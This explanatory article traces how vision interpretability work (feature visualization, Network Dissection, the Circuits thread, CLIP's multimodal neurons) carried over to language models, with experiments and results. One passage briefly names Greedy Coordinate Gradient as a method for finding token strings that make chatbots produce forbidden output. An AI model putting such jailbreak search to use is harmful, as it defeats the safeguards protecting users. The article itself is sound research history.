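# How late-2010s vision interpretability shaped the language model interpretability agenda

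## What vision interpretability was, and what it claimed by 2020

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does its task well. No engineer writes out the steps of the computation, so researchers have to look for them in the trained network.

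In the late 2010s, much of this research examined the insides of image classifiers. A few small groups found ways to identify what individual parts of a classifier respond to and how those parts combine. Many of the same people then brought their methods and assumptions to language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei dates the vision era to 2014 to 2020 and the first foundations of the language work to 2021, after he and the researcher Chris Olah had left OpenAI to start the AI company Anthropic. How well the vision methods worked on language models depended a good deal on how the two kinds of network differ.

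### From pixels to activations

An image classifier receives a picture as three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue) and returns a list of classes with a probability for each. The hidden layers sit between this input and output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a hidden layer's output as a three-dimensional block of numbers. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the detector, which engineers call a channel. The network applies the same detectors at every position, so a detector for floppy ears works anywhere in the image. Each number in the block is an activation, which measures how strongly one detector responds at one position. Researchers in this literature usually call a whole channel a neuron or a unit.

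The network computes a neuron's activation in two steps. It first takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations within a small window, such as five positions by five. It then replaces any negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU. Ignoring a constant offset, the activation is max(0, w · x), where x holds the activations in the window and w holds the neuron's weights. An earlier neuron excites the later one through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative weight.

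Researchers usually studied InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) notes that it won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. According to Google Research's post of the same title, the network sorts images into 1,000 classes, such as "snorkel" and "frying pan", using about ten layers with hundreds of neurons each. Every neuron runs on each overlapping patch of the image, so a single image produces hundreds of activations per neuron. Early layers respond to textures and simple patterns, middle layers to things like eyes and leaves, and the last layers to combinations close to the output classes. Distill, the online journal that published much of this research, put the total at around 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group of people could conceivably go through them one by one. A guided tour of the first five layers,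 also in Distill, covered the first 1,056.

*Building Blocks* used InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", for reasons researchers were still investigating. General claims about neural networks that rest on InceptionV1 are therefore subject to selection bias, because researchers chose it partly for being easy to interpret.

The activations of all neurons in a layer at one position form a list of numbers, or a vector. With 512 neurons, the vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space where each neuron is one axis. A direction is any weighted combination of the neurons, so a single neuron is the simplest kind of direction. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows that adding a neuron for "black and white" to one for "mosaic" gives a direction whose matching image is a black-and-white mosaic.

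Researchers already disagreed about whether the axes deserve special attention. Szegedy and colleagues had found random directions to be as meaningful as single neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found that single neurons were interpretable more often than random directions, and *Feature Visualization* reported anecdotally that random directions often make sense, but less often than neurons. Neurons might have some advantage because ReLU acts on each one separately, so the architecture itself singles out those axes. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call this a "privileged basis" and add that a network's representations can align with such axes but don't have to.

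### How a transformer differs

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in the way that best suits interpretability.

The model first turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at that token's position that every later layer can use and add to. Each layer has an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Both take their input from the stream through one linear map and add their result back through another. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

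Attention is the part that moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. To update position i, a head computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j for each position j up to i, where x_j is the residual stream vector at j. It mixes these into r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j and adds W_O r_i to the stream at i. W_V and W_O are learned matrices. The proportions A_ij sum to one and come from comparing x_i with each x_j through two further matrices, W_Q and W_K. A researcher can therefore study where a head takes information from, using W_Q and W_K, separately from what it copies, using W_V and W_O.

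The MLP layers contain the transformer's neurons and process each position separately. Each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Together, these layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

MLP neurons are the familiar part of a transformer for someone who has studied InceptionV1. Attention heads have no counterpart there. The residual stream is even less familiar because it has no privileged basis. If one rotated its axes and adjusted every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so its axes are no more worth studying than any other directions. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the approach from vision needed a thorough rethink. MLP neurons gave them the most trouble despite being familiar, and they had so little success with them that they worked mainly on attention-only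 models with at most two layers.

### Two groups of researchers

Two groups did most of the vision work that later mattered for language models. The first published in Distill. Olah and Ludwig Schubert of the Google Brain team wrote *Feature Visualization* with Alexander Mordvintsev of Google Research. The group credited Mordvintsev's earlier experiments with vision models as its starting point. In 2018 Olah began trying to explain neurons by the weights that feed into them. By 2020 he and Schubert were at OpenAI with Shan Carter, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov. Goh found the first recurring pattern in the weights, Cammarata extended the work to larger and deeper circuits, and Carter and Petrov helped build the tools. The group tended to study one network very closely, largely through pictures.

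The second group formed around Antonio Torralba at MIT, with Bolei Zhou, David Bau, Hendrik Strobelt and Jun-Yan Zhu, and leaned more toward measurement. In 2015 Zhou, Torralba and colleagues reported that object detectors emerge inside networks trained to recognize scenes. The group went on to match units with named concepts and to test what happens when units are removed. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) responded to other researchers' finding that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. The MIT group asked instead what a single unit contributes, and which of its characteristics predict that contribution. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) combined the group's work on classifiers and image generators. The two groups knew each other's work.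 *Feature Visualization* relied on the MIT finding about single neurons, and the OpenAI team thanked Strobelt in 2020.

### Saliency maps and the word "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe the saliency map as the dominant interpretability method in computer vision at the time. A saliency map is a heat map over the input picture that highlights the pixels that most influenced the classification. *Building Blocks* objected that a single pixel means little apart from its neighbors, and that such maps show one class at a time and leave out the hidden layers. Researchers also increasingly doubted that the maps were reliable. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set his work apart. He recalled in 2024 that a senior colleague at Google Brain, put off by saliency maps, had dismissed all interpretability as "bullshit", and that he wanted a term that would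 persuade people like that to look again. The word first appeared in public in Distill's Circuits thread, a series of short articles that ran from March 2020 to April 2021, where it referred to explaining neurons "in terms of their weights". Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition when the work moved to language models, comparing the task to a programmer reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. The term has since loosened, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current uses, the broadest of which covers all interpretability research.

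### The three claims of *Zoom In*

The Circuits thread opened on March 10, 2020 with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set out what the OpenAI team believed. It followed the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of them survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong. The team called its own three claims "speculative" but thought a strong view was worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong. It meant the claims partly as statements of fact about neural networks and partly as advice on how to study them.

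The first claim is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that researchers can rigorously study and understand them. The essay's glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning one number computed from the picture. A feature is meaningful if it genuinely responds to some property a person could put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

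Olah and colleagues knew that this was contentious. Skeptical researchers had argued that networks rely mostly on texture or on patterns people cannot perceive, and that others were misreading neurons that seemed meaningful. Olah's team thought the disagreement arose partly because the field lacked language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate with the object. Their evidence was a few carefully worked examples, chiefly neurons that detect curves, and thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, which had persuaded them that the typical neuron is understandable. The examples are strong evidence about those neurons, but the claim about the typical neuron rests on the team's experience.

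The claim is about directions, but the team mostly studied individual neurons and turned to combinations of neurons where individual ones failed. One InceptionV1 neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The team named such neurons "polysemantic" and called them a major challenge for the whole program. Polysemantic neurons do not refute the claim that features are directions, but they mean researchers cannot rely on examining neurons one at a time to find features.

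**Circuits.** The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be studied rigorously. A circuit is a subgraph of the network made up of a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights between them. The argument is that a neuron's activation is computed from a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so a weight has a meaning if a researcher knows what the neurons at both ends detect. A car detector in InceptionV1, for instance, has weights that favor windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

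The claim about circuits depends on the claim about features, because a weight between two polysemantic neurons has no single interpretation. Where the features are clear, circuit claims can be tested in a way that most interpretability work of the period could not, because somebody who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights are changed. But a circuit covers a tiny piece of a model's behavior, and Olah and colleagues could only hope that, with enough effort, statements about the whole model would break down into statements about circuits.

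The third claim, **universality**, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues described their evidence for it as "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of low-level features, including the curve detectors, in several image classifiers with different architectures, and also in models trained on pictures of places rather than ImageNet's objects. They had not done the comparison they said a proper demonstration would need, which was to show that several well-characterized features are the same, not merely correlated, in many models, and then that the weights between those features are the same too.

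They did not regard this claim as essential, but whether it was true would determine what sort of science was possible. If it held in a strong form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every new model. If it was mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of models that mattered to society and hope those stopped changing every year.

All three claims are about neural networks in general, but nearly all the evidence came from image classifiers, especially InceptionV1. Language models were the obvious place to test how broadly the claims held.

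### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

For each line of vision work, the first counterpart in language models came one to six years later.

- 2017. Vision: *Network Dissection*. Language: *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023).
- November 2017. Vision: *Feature Visualization*. Language: *Softmax Linear Units* (2022).
- 2018. Vision: *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Language: *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021); for units of both kinds of network, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025).
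- 2018. Vision: TCAV, by Kim and colleagues. Language: steering vectors, by Subramani and colleagues (2022); the note on steering in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026).
- 2019. Vision: *GAN Dissection*. Language: *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).
- March 2020. Vision: polysemantic neurons and superposition in *Zoom In*. Language: *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022); *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023); the note on sparse autoencoders in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026).
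- March 2020 to April 2021. Vision: the Circuits thread. Language: *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021); *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022); *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025).

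## Feature visualization, and why language models got example lists instead

All three claims in *Zoom In* depend on researchers being able to find out what a neuron detects. For image models, the Circuits researchers relied heavily on feature visualization, which generates a picture that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The technique works badly on text, so language model researchers have mostly read lists of the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. This was a loss, although experiments with human subjects suggest that the pictures were less informative than they looked.

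### Drawing what a neuron responds to

Feature visualization changes the input image while keeping the trained network's weights fixed. The researcher picks a neuron, feeds the network random noise and computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the pixels, which is how much the activation would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. Each round then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, replacing the image x with x + η∇a(x), where a(x) is the activation on x and η is a small step size. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 rounds of a refined version of this procedure for most of its pictures.

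The same procedure works for a whole channel, a whole layer or an output class. For a class, the researchers got better pictures by raising the score that the network later converts into a probability, rather than the probability itself, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely. That doesn't make the picture look more like the chosen class.

Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea of feature visualization in 2009. Google's DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka presented in 2015, applied it to entire layers. DeepDream exaggerated whatever a layer already responded to in an image, producing psychedelic pictures.

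On its own, the recipe produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but means almost nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why, but they attributed part of the noise to layers that shrink the image. Such a layer moves its window several pixels at a time, so some pixels fall inside more windows than others and the gradient has a checkerboard pattern. The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often invisibly to people, in ways that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Hardly any possible arrangements of pixels look like photographs, and nothing in the recipe keeps the search near the ones that do.

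Most notable papers on the technique therefore proposed some way of keeping it there. One family of fixes suppresses high frequencies, either by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels or by blurring the image at each step. This removes noise but also discourages real edges. Another fix shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each step. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment stops working when the image moves, but a dog's ear still looks like an ear. Small changes are enough. The 2017 article used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to five degrees and rescaling of up to 5%.

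The article's main technical contribution was to store the image as a set of waves of different frequencies (its Fourier transform), scaled so that all frequencies had equal energy, with the usual correlations between red, green and blue removed. This changes the direction of steepest ascent but not the goal or its best solutions, and the search tends to build large shapes before fine detail. Olah and his coauthors could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also steered it toward different solutions.

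A stronger fix is to search only among images that a trained image generator can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear whether a detail came from the classifier or the generator. The article describes a trade-off that ranges from no constraint, which produces adversarial noise, to the strongest constraint, which allows only real photographs from a dataset.

Even a clean picture may show only one of the things a neuron responds to. The article's remedy was to optimize several pictures at once and reward differences between them. For each picture, the program computes how strongly every pair of channels fires together, G_ij = Σ a_i a_j, summed over positions, and penalizes pictures whose tables of G_ij are similar. One neuron seemed at first to detect the tops of dogs' heads, since its picture had eyes and downward curves. Some of the diverse pictures had no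 eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture. The photographs that excited it were broadly consistent with this, and even included a spoon with a furlike texture and color. However, rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

The article's reason for optimizing an image, rather than searching the dataset for photographs that excite the neuron, is that optimization separates causes from things that merely accompany them. Suppose that every photograph at the top of a neuron's list shows a tower against the sky. A researcher can't tell from the list whether the tower or the sky matters, but an image optimized from noise should include sky only if sky raises the activation.

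*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined these pictures with other techniques in 2018 and was accompanied by Lucid, a free software library for making them. The activation atlas of 2019 showed combinations of neurons that occur on real photographs, rather than single neurons. Carter and colleagues ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, took one activation vector from each and laid the vectors out on a flat map with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and drew a feature visualization of each average. The map also suggested experiments. Noodles appeared near "wok", and pasting noodles onto a picture of a frying pan could make the network classify it as a wok.

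### Testing the pictures on people

Researchers had used these pictures for years before anyone measured whether they help a person predict what a hidden layer will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for one channel, either synthetic images made by the 2017 method or photographs from the dataset. They then had to pick which of two new photographs strongly excited that channel.

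In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people repeated the result. With one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that the 2017 article had singled out as especially interpretable gave no significant advantage.

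The task does favor photographs, since participants had to make judgments about other photographs. A person could also score well by noticing the sky when the neuron detects towers. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested the causal argument more directly. In more than 12,000 trials, 323 crowdworkers and two experts had to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation, which should be easy for someone who knows what causes the activation. The synthetic images helped, but not noticeably more than photographs did. This result is more damaging because researchers made the synthetic images to show causes.

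Feature visualization is also limited in principle, because knowing where a function peaks reveals little about the rest of it. In 2023 researchers proved that the method can reliably explain only a very small class of functions, and they built networks whose visualizations can mislead. A small added circuit distinguishes synthetic images from photographs, so a neuron's visualization shows whatever the network's designers chose while the network treats photographs as before. The researchers found that ordinary networks, which have no such circuit, also process synthetic images quite differently from photographs.

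Defenders can point out that the 2017 article never offered the pictures as sufficient evidence. It described feature visualization as one building block among several and used photographs to check guesses based on the pictures. The pictures can also settle questions that photographs leave open. For the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars, the visualizations contained a whole cat's head with whiskers, as well as chrome and car corners. This counted against the idea that the neuron detects a shape shared by cats' eyes and headlights. The human studies count against treating a visualization as a reliable summary of a neuron, but not against using it as a source of hypotheses.

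### CLIP, between images and text

In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, which has a vision network and a language network trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the vision network with the tools they had used on InceptionV1. They found neurons that respond to the same idea in several forms. A "Spider-Man" neuron, for instance, fires for photographs of spiders, for the comic book hero and for an image of the written word "spider". In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, the team judged 76% interpretable and a further 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts.

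Such neurons are hard to draw because the optimizer usually blends the different forms into nonsense or shows only one. Goh devised faceted feature visualization, which lets the researcher choose the form that appears. The researcher collects images on a theme, such as faces or written text, and trains a linear classifier with weights w to recognize the theme from the activations g(x) of an early layer. If f computes the neuron's activation from g(x), the new objective is f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second term favors early-layer activity that both fits the theme and contributes to the neuron's activation. The same emotion neuron can then produce a facial expression under one theme and written words under another. The team struggled to produce visualizations from the largest CLIP models and did not know why. *Unlocking Feature Visualization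 for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) later addressed the more general problem of visualizing deep networks.

The team also looked beyond the strongest activations, sorting more than 400 images by how strongly each one excited a neuron for East Africa. The strongest activations came from flags and country names, but medium activations were far more common and seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. Neither a feature visualization nor a short list of top examples would have shown that.

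CLIP can read text in images, which made it vulnerable to what the team called a typographic attack. CLIP's top class for a plain photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. When the word "pizza" was written over the photograph eight times, the top class was "pizza", at 83.7%. The most successful attacks worked on 97% of images while changing about 7% of the pixels. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work, notes that a pen and paper are enough. The researchers found some of the attack words by trying short class names. They found others by looking for neurons sensitive to particular text, such as a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. With this second method, they used knowledge of what a neuron responds to to predict a failure of the whole system.

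*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also contains an early attempt at a text version of feature visualization. CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image, so the team could search for the caption that best fits a single vision neuron by making small changes to the text and keeping those that raised the score. For a neuron that responds to shocked faces, one result began with "omg!" and then broke into fragments. The team hand-picked the emotion examples in the article from 28.

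### Why the method stalls on text

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, explain the obstacle with colors. A pixel can change gradually from green to red, but the word "green" in a sentence can't change gradually to "red" because there are no words in between.

One could instead run the image recipe on embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to tokens, because these can change smoothly, and read off the nearest word at the end. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* on Imaginet, a small pre-transformer model that learned from image captions. The optimized vectors ended up far from any word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity to the nearest one of only 0.24, where 1 would mean the same direction.

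Their better method optimized a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary at each position. It used a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which began with broad mixtures and slowly forced nearly all the weight onto one word. The resulting five-word phrases excited neurons significantly more than the best phrases from the captions. They could also reveal more about what a neuron responded to. For a neuron that helps predict the word "race", the best caption phrase was about horses, while the optimized one mentioned both horses and motorcycles.

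The success did not carry over to BERT, a much larger transformer that Google published in 2018. Bäuerle and Wexler started from sentences that already activated a neuron strongly, and the optimizer often failed to find inputs that activated it as much. In one run the best word for the position was "hands", but its weight in the mixture shrank early and the search could not recover it. By the end, only three word fragments remained, and none of them activated the neuron much. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to its neighbors in embedding space. A gradient is useful when nearby inputs have similar effects, and here they often didn't. The same technique worked comparatively well for reconstructing a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, especially in early layers, so the basic approach was not simply broken.

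Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that the result be a word. They optimized a single unconstrained input vector for each of 924 BERT neurons and compared it with every word in the vocabulary. The optimized vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best words produced 1.28, or about 3% as much. The word nearest to an optimized vector had an average similarity to it of 0.124, slightly less than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit", and was almost never the word that activated the neuron most.

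Baeumel and colleagues concluded that single neurons do not generally stand for words. The 3% figure is weak evidence for this, though the conclusion may be right. They used unconstrained gradient ascent, which produces adversarial noise in image models, and the vectors it produced are unlike any that BERT receives in ordinary use. These vectors may well be the textual equivalent of the noisy images that vision researchers got before the fixes. Those fixes have no obvious counterpart for text. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels leaves the scene the same, but a small change to a sentence can alter its meaning completely.

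### Lists of examples, and an illusion

The substitute is to run the model over a large collection of text, record each neuron's activation on every token, and read the passages with the highest activations. Most of the computation goes into running the model, and one run can cover thousands of neurons. The passages are real text, so there is no noise to remove, and from 2023 researchers could have another language model read the lists and label each neuron. The results with photographs gave some reason to expect that switching to example lists would do little harm.

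But a list shows only what occurs alongside high activation in one collection of text. If a topic and a writing style usually occur together there, the list can't show which one causes the activation. It also leaves out anything missing from the collection, which is typically smaller than the model's training data.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how far example lists can mislead a reader. The team at Google took about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels. For unit 221 in BERT's last layer, the top Quora sentences were all questions about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the top sentences described dated historical events. In the novels, they described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list alone would have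 supported a confident label, but the labels would have been unrelated.

The team then checked whether this was typical. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the top of a list or was chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, but in only 14% of the random sets. The annotators were therefore not just imagining the patterns, but a unit had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four sources.

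Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the geometry of BERT's sentence vectors. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and a linear classifier can tell the datasets apart. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbors, so they share a theme even if the direction represents nothing. The researchers also acknowledge that annotator error may have contributed, and recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

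Random directions produced patterns just as often as single units, at 82%. In image models, single neurons had done better than random directions. Part of the difference may come from what counted as a neuron. The BERT units were coordinates of the last layer's output vector, which is part of the residual stream, and there is little reason to expect the residual stream's axes to be special. The experiment shows that a tidy list of examples is poor evidence of a meaningful unit, since a random direction gives one too, but it doesn't show that neurons inside MLP layers are equally arbitrary.

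One way to guard against the illusion is to choose the text and the neurons more carefully. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one specific next token, using the Pile, a collection of many smaller text datasets. Every set of top prompts came from at least two of those datasets, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reaches its highest activations only in one kind of text.

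### Optimized text comes back

Text optimization improved when researchers borrowed methods from attacks on chatbots. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an effective way to search for a string of tokens that makes a model produce forbidden output. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) adapted GCG to search for text that strongly activates a chosen neuron.

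The search starts from random prompts of 12 tokens. At each position, the gradient gives a rough estimate of how the activation would change if the token were replaced with any other in the vocabulary. The program makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a promising candidate, runs the model on all of them and keeps the best. It repeats this 300 times. Because the model is run on real tokens, the gradient is needed only to choose candidates, and a bad choice does little harm. To avoid gibberish, the program maximizes f(t) − λC(t), where f(t) is the activation on prompt t and C(t) is how improbable the text is on average, according to the model. It keeps eight prompts, each with a different value of λ, so the researcher can choose afterwards between readable text and a stronger activation.

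In Pythia-12B, an open language model, Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron that responds to phrases like "for example" and "i.e.". Using optimized prompts, they found that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates it, and that several such phrases together activate it more than any one alone. The optimized prompts activated the neuron somewhat more than the highest-activating passages of equal fluency from 500 million tokens of ordinary text. Many unrelated prompts could also activate it moderately, so calling it a neuron for "for example" phrases describes it only partly.

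But the method was inconsistent. Sixty runs on that neuron produced maximum activations ranging from 2.4 to 10.2. For random directions in the residual stream, searching 100 million tokens of real text worked slightly better than optimization when the optimized prompts had to be reasonably fluent. For an early-layer neuron, the optimized prompts were no easier to understand than anything else about it.

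Researchers have since turned from neurons to the directions found by sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into simpler parts. *ContextBench* (2025) provides a standard test for this work and adds search variants in which a language model helps rewrite the prompts. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) examined why the search gets stuck. They found that token swaps that improved the activation were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking of candidates, although the largest improvements clustered near the top. The gradient thus predicts only weakly which swaps will help, much as Bäuerle and Wexler had suspected. ADAPT relies on it less. It first builds several separate groups of prompts from the model's own predictions of likely tokens, then improves them with a mix of gradient-guided and ordinary swaps. On 486 directions in Google's Gemma 2 2B, it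 beat GCG 70% of the time.

Three raters also scored prompts for 60 of these directions and found ADAPT's significantly easier to interpret. Penalizing gibberish did not help. Prompts with high activations tended to be understandable even when they were not fluent, which is encouraging because unconstrained optimization of images gives noise. But the raters, one of them an author, could see an explanation of each direction and its top examples while they scored. The ratings therefore show that the prompts match what dataset search had already found, but not that a person could work out the meaning from the prompts alone.

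Example lists remain the standard method in 2026, and they still take less compute than optimization for surveying thousands of directions at once. Cardoso and colleagues think optimization is most useful for studying a few directions, or combinations of them, where scanning a whole corpus would be wasteful. They used ADAPT to maximize two directions together, one for Marvel films and one for magnets, and it produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", which refers to Tony Stark, a character in the films.

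Example lists are now common in vision too, and the complaint about correlation has returned there. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model a blank white image, added one direction to its visual activations and asked it what it saw. This tests what a direction causes later in the model, whereas feature visualization looks for what activates the direction. Among the 300 directions where explanations from steering and from top images differed most, the top-image explanations often named an animal when the direction represented the background, such as the branches around a bird. The steering explanations never did this, but they were worse overall. In Gemma 3, images generated from them activated the right direction more than a random image did 68% of the time, compared with up to 79% for explanations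 from top images. Giving the model both the top images and the added direction raised this to 84%.

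## Network Dissection and the automatic labelling of neurons

With both feature visualizations and example lists, a person has to name what a neuron detects. This is slow for a network with thousands of neurons, and two people can look at the same pictures and choose different names. In 2017 the MIT group used a labeled dataset and a formula to choose the names instead. Language model researchers still wanted to label every neuron automatically, but they dropped the labeled dataset, which had provided the easiest way to count a label's mistakes.

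### Scoring a neuron against a fixed vocabulary

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each neuron as a detector for one visual concept and measured how well it detected that concept. They merged several existing image collections into a dataset called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. For most concepts, people had marked the exact pixels that belong to them. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

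The program runs the network on every image and finds, for each neuron k, the threshold T_k that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset. It enlarges the neuron's coarse activation map to the size of the picture and marks the pixels where the activation reaches T_k. These pixels are the neuron's active region, M_k. If L_c is the set of pixels labeled with concept c, the score is the intersection over union:

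IoU = |M_k ∩ L_c| / |M_k ∪ L_c|

The program adds up both counts over the whole dataset before dividing. Each neuron gets the label of its best-scoring concept, and it counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose the dataset had only 10,000 pixels. A neuron would then be active on 50 of them. If lamps cover 100 pixels, and 30 of the active pixels lie on lamps, the union is 50 + 100 − 30 = 120 pixels and the IoU is 30/120 = 0.25, roughly the score of the best bus and airplane detectors the group found. The 20 active pixels outside the lamps and the 70 lamp pixels where the neuron was inactive both lower the score.

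The cutoff of 0.04 is lenient. If a concept and a neuron's active region each cover 50 pixels, an overlap of four pixels gives 4/96, or about 0.042. The neuron then counts as a detector although 92% of its active region lies outside the concept. Chance alone would give an overlap of about a quarter of a pixel, so the match still means something, but "detector" overstates it. The formula also penalizes concepts that cover large areas. If sky covered 2,000 of the 10,000 pixels, a neuron that fired only on sky could score at most 50/2,000 = 0.025, which is below the cutoff. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cutoff changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

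Network Dissection also asked crowdworkers whether each label described most of the image regions that activated a neuron. The test used AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, and covered only neurons that people had been able to interpret. In the last of these layers, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden had few labels for the simple patterns found there.

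### What the counts showed

Color and texture detectors dominated the early layers, and object and part detectors became more common in the later ones. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, ranked five architectures by the number of different concepts detected in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. GoogLeNet is InceptionV1, the network that the Distill group favored for its meaningful neurons.

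That ranking partly reflects the layer's width. In a workshop talk, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, the group gave the following counts for objects alone, where "Places" is a dataset of scenes such as kitchens and coasts.

| Network and training data | Neurons that detect objects | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places | 81 | 40 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
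| ResNet, Places | 774 | 84 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 858 | 75 |

AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 neurons and ResNet's has 2,048. The share of neurons that detect objects is therefore similar in the networks trained on Places, at 32% for AlexNet and 38% for ResNet. When the group tripled the width of AlexNet's last layer, many more concepts appeared, although accuracy stayed about the same. Widening it further added little.

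The training task also affected which concepts neurons detected. Networks trained on scenes had detectors for a greater number of distinct concepts than networks trained on objects, presumably because recognizing a kitchen involves recognizing stoves and sinks. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to color grayscale images had almost no color detectors. The group hypothesized that neurons come to represent whatever the task requires.

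A label based on overlap doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron, so the group tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* by setting neurons to zero. In a VGG scene classifier, the four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%). Removing the 20 most important neurons reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy across all 365 scene types fell by less than a percentage point. The group ran similar tests on image generators.

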